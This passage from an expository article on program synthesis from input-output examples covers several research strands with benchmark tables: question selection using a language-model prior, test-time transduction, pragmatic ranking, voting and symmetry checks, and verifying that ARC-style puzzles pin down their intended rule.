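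This reverses the setting of the teaching dimension, where a teacher who knows the rule picks the examples. It also differs from counterexample-guided synthesis, where a checker with a full specification supplies them.

### Choosing the most informative question

Chan and Cotterell developed a method of choosing questions for programs in ordinary Python, using a language model as the prior.

1. A language model generates 64 plausible inputs, which stay fixed.
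2. A language model writes 64 programs based on the examples. The system discards those that don't fit and groups the rest into classes that give the same outputs on all 64 inputs. A class's weight depends on the probabilities the model gives to its programs.
3. The system picks the input whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the class the most, and the user supplies the output.
4. The system removes the programs that disagree with the answer, and asks the model for new ones if too few remain.
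5. When one class has more than half of the weight, the system returns a program from it.

The best question in step 3 is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Suppose the classes that return "M.J.W.", "M.W." and "M.J." for "Mary Jane Watson" have weights of 45%, 35% and 20%. Asking about that name then gives about 1.51 bits of information on average. Asking about "Ada Lovelace" gives none, because every class returns "A.L.".

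Chan and Cotterell also calculate the least information that an answer can carry, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely answer. For "Mary Jane Watson" this is −log₂ 0.45, or about 1.15 bits. If every answer carries at least γ bits, and the intended class starts with a weight *p* of at most 1/2, the number of questions is at most

⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

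The bound follows from how the weights change. If the system gave an answer probability *q*, receiving that answer divides the weight of every surviving class by *q*. When each answer carries at least one bit, *q* is at most 1/2, so the weight of the intended class at least doubles with each answer. A class that starts at 1/64 reaches at least 1/2 after five questions. The system stops only when a class's weight exceeds 1/2, so it may need a sixth question. The formula gives the same result, log₂ 32 + 1 = 6.

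If each answer carries only half a bit, *q* can be as high as 71%, and the weight is only guaranteed to grow by a factor of √2 with each answer. The weight can then take ten questions to reach 1/2, and the limit is 11.

The program's accuracy depends on how many inputs the system generates for comparing programs, most of which the user never sees. The required accuracy therefore does not directly determine the number of questions. If the returned program is in the intended class and has prior weight *p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on similar inputs is at most (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/N, where *N* is the number of generated inputs. This is the Occam bound with ln(1/p) in place of ln|H|. For a program with a weight of 1/64, 64 inputs and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 11%, although the user may have answered only six questions. More inputs would reduce this figure,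 but they would also split the classes more finely, which lowers their weights and can mean more questions.

### Stopping at the wrong program

The method returns a wrong program if and only if some class with more prior weight than the intended one agrees with every answer so far. Suppose the prior gives first bit 60% of the weight and parity 40%. First bit has more than half of the weight, so the system returns it without asking about 0100. If the user meant parity, this is the wrong program, and asking about 0100 would have prevented the error.

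This policy is sensible if the weights are accurate, because a rule with a weight of 60% would then be right 60% of the time. But in tests the language models' weights were much too confident. Chan and Cotterell used CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions whose names are hidden. The learner starts with one or ten examples and can see up to 30 in total. Chan and Cotterell compared their method with an agent, a language model that chooses its own inputs and decides when to stop. The table shows the results with one starting example.

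| Model | Agent correct | Method correct | Method stopped at a wrong program | No sampled program fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 52% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6% | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| Ministral 8B | 24% | 17% | 42% | 40% |

The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo 3 with ten starting examples. The largest reduction in the average number of examples was from 19.5 to 9.0, for Qwen2.5 7B with one starting example. Ministral did worse with the method than as an agent in both settings.

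Runs that returned a program used 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the starting one, so most stopped after one or two questions. For every model, the most heavily weighted class was correct far less often than its weight implied. Chan and Cotterell note that the benchmark's functions may not be ones people would find plausible, so the weights could be more accurate for real users' rules.

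Choosing good questions mattered less than having good candidates. The guaranteed information from the method's questions averaged between 0.70 and 0.99 bits, roughly twice that from randomly chosen questions. This saved about one example per run, but Chan and Cotterell tried four ways of choosing questions and found that accuracy never differed by more than about six percentage points. A question can only select among programs that the model has written. Raising the number of sampled programs from 64 to 256 kept improving accuracy.

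The experiment probably overstates how well the method works, for two reasons. First, the 64 comparison inputs came from a model that had seen all ten of the benchmark's starting examples, even when the learner had seen only one. Generating them from the single visible example lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy from 34% to 28%, still above the agent's 25%, and changed the other models' accuracy by at most two points. Second, the answers to the learner's questions came from the hidden function, so they were always correct. A real user will sometimes make a mistake, and in this method a single wrong answer permanently removes the intended program.

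### Using the inputs that still need answers

A spreadsheet user who has filled in one row has usually left many others blank. The candidate programs can give different outputs for the blank rows, and a language model can often guess which output is right. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, use these guesses to choose a program without asking the user anything more.

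One system has a language model write a set of programs, keeps those that fit the examples, and runs them on all the inputs that still need outputs. For each input, it counts how many programs the least helpful answer would eliminate, and it picks the input where that number is highest. A second language model chooses the most plausible of the programs' outputs for that input. The system removes every program that gives a different output and repeats these steps until all the remaining programs give the same outputs.

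In one task, the example turns "ILP 2009, Leuven, Belgium, July 02-04, 2009" into "Belgium". Another row contains "Corvallis, OR, USA". Some programs extract "OR" from it, others extract "USA", and others return nothing. The model chose "USA", which reduced six sets of outputs to two. Nothing in the example shows that the user wants a country, so the choice relied on background knowledge that Belgium and the USA are countries and Oregon is not.

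The method fails when the inputs have no meaning for the model to use. In another task, the example turns "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" into "wor". The intended rule returns everything before the first capital letter, but "return the first three letters" also fits. For an input that began "htvpA", the model chose "htv" instead of the right answer, "htvp", and so eliminated the correct program. Lee and colleagues say it would be better to ask the user in such cases.

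A description in words doesn't always help either. One task was to write a function that checks whether a string contains an "a" followed by two or three "b"s. The model classed "abbbba" as failing, presumably because it has four "b"s, but the expected answer was a pass.

The next table gives the share of tasks on which every output was right. Playgol contains text transformations, MBPP+ contains Python tasks with written descriptions, and 1D-ARC is a one-row version of ARC. Each task came with one example. For each input, the majority vote takes the most common output among the programs that fit the example.

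| Tasks | Random fitting program | Majority vote | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playgol | 76.9% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| MBPP+ | 56.9% | 55.7% | 59.1% |
| 1D-ARC | 25.0% | 28.9% | 38.9% |

With a different way of generating programs, the method raised accuracy on 1D-ARC from 16.7% to 49.4%. These figures come from single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

On 119 Playgol tasks where the candidates included both right and wrong programs, Lee and colleagues' method was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% when GPT-4.1 predicted every output directly. Recognising a correct output seems easier for the model than producing one. The method also made fewer calls to GPT-4.1, 131 instead of 476, although it first had to generate the programs with a smaller model.

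### Why did the person choose these examples?

A pragmatic learner considers why the user chose these examples, as well as which programs fit them. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings. If a user gives the example "123-7890", a pattern that accepts every string fits, but someone who wanted that pattern would probably have chosen an example less like a phone number.

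For example, suppose rule A accepts one or more 0s followed by exactly one 1, and rule B accepts one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s, including none. The user can give 0, 01 or 011 as an example, and gives 01.

1. A literal learner gives each rule 50% after seeing 01, because both accept it. After 0 or 011 it would be certain of B.
2. A user who means A has to show 01. A user who means B favours strings that would lead the literal learner to B, so the three strings have relative weights of 1, 1/2 and 1. That user shows 01 only 20% of the time.
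3. The pragmatic learner compares 100% with 20%, and gives A a probability of 5/6, or about 83%.

The same calculation does not help with the six four-bit strings. Suppose the only candidates are first bit and parity. A helpful user with either rule in mind would have shown a string such as 0100, on which the two rules differ. Choosing six strings on which they agree is equally unlikely under both rules, so each stays at 50%.

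The full calculation considers every program and every example the user might have given, which is too slow for live use even with a few thousand programs. Pu and colleagues therefore ran it in advance on simulated conversations and condensed the results into a single ranking of all programs. The live system then returns the highest-ranked program that fits the user's examples. The researchers prove that for a single example, some fixed ranking reproduces the full calculation's order exactly. With several examples, a fixed ranking may only approximate that order, because the full calculation can rank one program above another after some examples and below it after others.

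In one study, eight people each tried to convey four regular expressions, from a set of 3,500, to both a ranked system and a literal one. The ranked system found the right expression 94% of the time, and the literal one 66%. The study was small, but ranking also did better when Pu and colleagues replayed a larger set of recorded sessions, from two domains, in which people had given examples to literal systems.

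| System | 350 regular expressions | 17,976 grid patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 28% | 64% |
| Full pragmatic calculation | 88% | 75% |
| Ranking learned by repeated swaps | 82% | 72% |
| Ranking learned by a neural network | 35% | 78% |

The rankings ran more than 100 times faster than the full calculation, but neither way of learning them was best in both domains. Replays also can't show how people would have changed their examples in response to a different system's guesses.

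For larger languages, *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* describes training a neural network on examples that a simulated helpful user chose. The network succeeded 23 percentage points more often than one trained without such examples, a relative gain of 51%. It did as well as one trained on examples that people chose.

This assumes that the person chose the examples to be informative. Spreadsheet users often just fill in the first row. The user who typed 1993 next to "Missing page numbers, 1993" may have had no reason for picking that row, and a learner that treats the choice as evidence could be misled.

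### Votes and symmetries

Voting works when the model writes programs for the intended rule more often than for any single wrong rule, but it adds no information about what the user wants. Lee and colleagues' results give some support for this condition. On the 119 Playgol tasks with both right and wrong candidates, a randomly chosen program was right 67% of the time. When they first merged programs with identical outputs, so that each behaviour counted once, a random choice was right only 38% of the time. The correct behaviour was therefore more common among the samples than the typical wrong one.

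But voting cannot correct a shortcut that most of the programs share. Chan and Cotterell tested a voting method that sampled 112 programs, about as many as their own method used, and asked no questions. With Qwen2.5 32B, voting was right on 22% of the functions and their own method on 34%. The difference was statistically significant for five of the six models.

Known symmetries provide another check. BARC used them when it compared its answers across recoloured and flipped copies of a puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a system that ranks answers similarly. It presents each puzzle in 16 versions, combining eight rotations and reflections with two recolourings. A network searches for likely answers to each version, and the system reverses the changes in those answers. It then scores each answer by how often the search found it and the probability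 the network assigns it in eight new versions.

The whole system averaged 29% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with the network's original weights. Nguyen and Trinh did not measure how much the ranking contributed, but similar voting clearly helped the Tiny Recursive Model.

A symmetry can expose a shortcut that depends on arbitrary labels. Claude Sonnet 4's rule for one ConceptARC puzzle sorted colours by their numerical codes, and swapping the colours would usually change which one came second. But a symmetry cannot separate two rules that it leaves unchanged. Reordering the last three bits in all six strings changes neither the first bit nor the parity of any string. Likewise, rotating the puzzle with the blue lines does not show whether a line must go through a box or only touch it. The symmetry must also hold for the task. Swapping letters throughout a column of names is not a valid symmetry,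 because it would destroy the meaning of "Mr.".

### Can a designer check that the examples identify a rule?

People who design puzzles know the intended rule, so they can look for competing rules before anyone tries to solve the puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh did this for a collection of 12,000 rules and 95,993 ARC-style tasks. They first ran each candidate rule on a fixed set of grids to check that the rules differed. No two of the 89,600 candidates had the same code, but about 39% behaved like an earlier candidate on those grids, in most cases after allowing for rotations and reflections.

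Each task has five demonstrations and one test pair. A program generated the grids and accepted a task only if it passed these checks:

- The intended rule reproduces all six pairs.
- Every stage of the rule changes the output in at least two pairs.
- Up to eight of the most similar rules, and every rule that differs by one element of its code, are wrong on at least two pairs.
- Twelve simple shortcut solvers fail. They include returning the input unchanged, replacing colours from a table, cropping the grid and copying an output from a demonstration.

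Requiring competing rules to fail on two pairs matters because one pair is held out as the test. Suppose a designer adds only 0100→1 to the six four-bit examples and uses it as the test. The solver then sees only the original six, which fit both the first-bit and parity rules. If the designer also adds 0010→1, at least one of the two new examples remains among the demonstrations and rules out the first-bit rule.

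About 71% of the rules they tried produced at least one valid task. The shortcut solvers had solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of Nguyen and Trinh's earlier generators, so such shortcuts are common when nobody checks for them.

These checks cover only a finite list of competitors, so some other rule could still fit all five demonstrations and fail on the test. The checks also don't show that anyone could find the intended rule from the examples, and Nguyen and Trinh did not test this with people. Their fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, solved between one and five of 30 such tasks, depending on the version and how long it could reason. Some of the rules are very intricate, such as replacing each object with a binary code for its width and packing the codes from left to right.

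### How often is a program that fits right on the test?

Nguyen and Trinh also measured how often fitting all the demonstrations is enough on real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have about three demonstrations each. After Qwen3.8-27B gave its answer as a grid, they had it write the transformation as a Python program, which they ran on the demonstrations and the test input.

| Model | Programs written | Fitted every demonstration | Also right on the test |
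|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 344 | 98 | 76 (78%) |
| Fine-tuned | 172 | 37 | 27 (73%) |

About a quarter of the programs that fitted the examples were therefore wrong on the test input. The figure was about 9% in the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues on the original ARC, but those experiments used different puzzles and models and sampled a different number of programs. Some of the wrong programs may have used a shortcut rule, while others may have had the right idea but a coding mistake that only the test grid exposed, and Nguyen and Trinh do not distinguish between these cases.

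A program that fits the examples is still much better evidence than a grid alone. The fine-tuned model's grids were right on 41 of 172 test inputs. Nguyen and Trinh replaced the grid with a fitting program's output wherever such a program existed, which raised the number to 50 without losing any correct answers.
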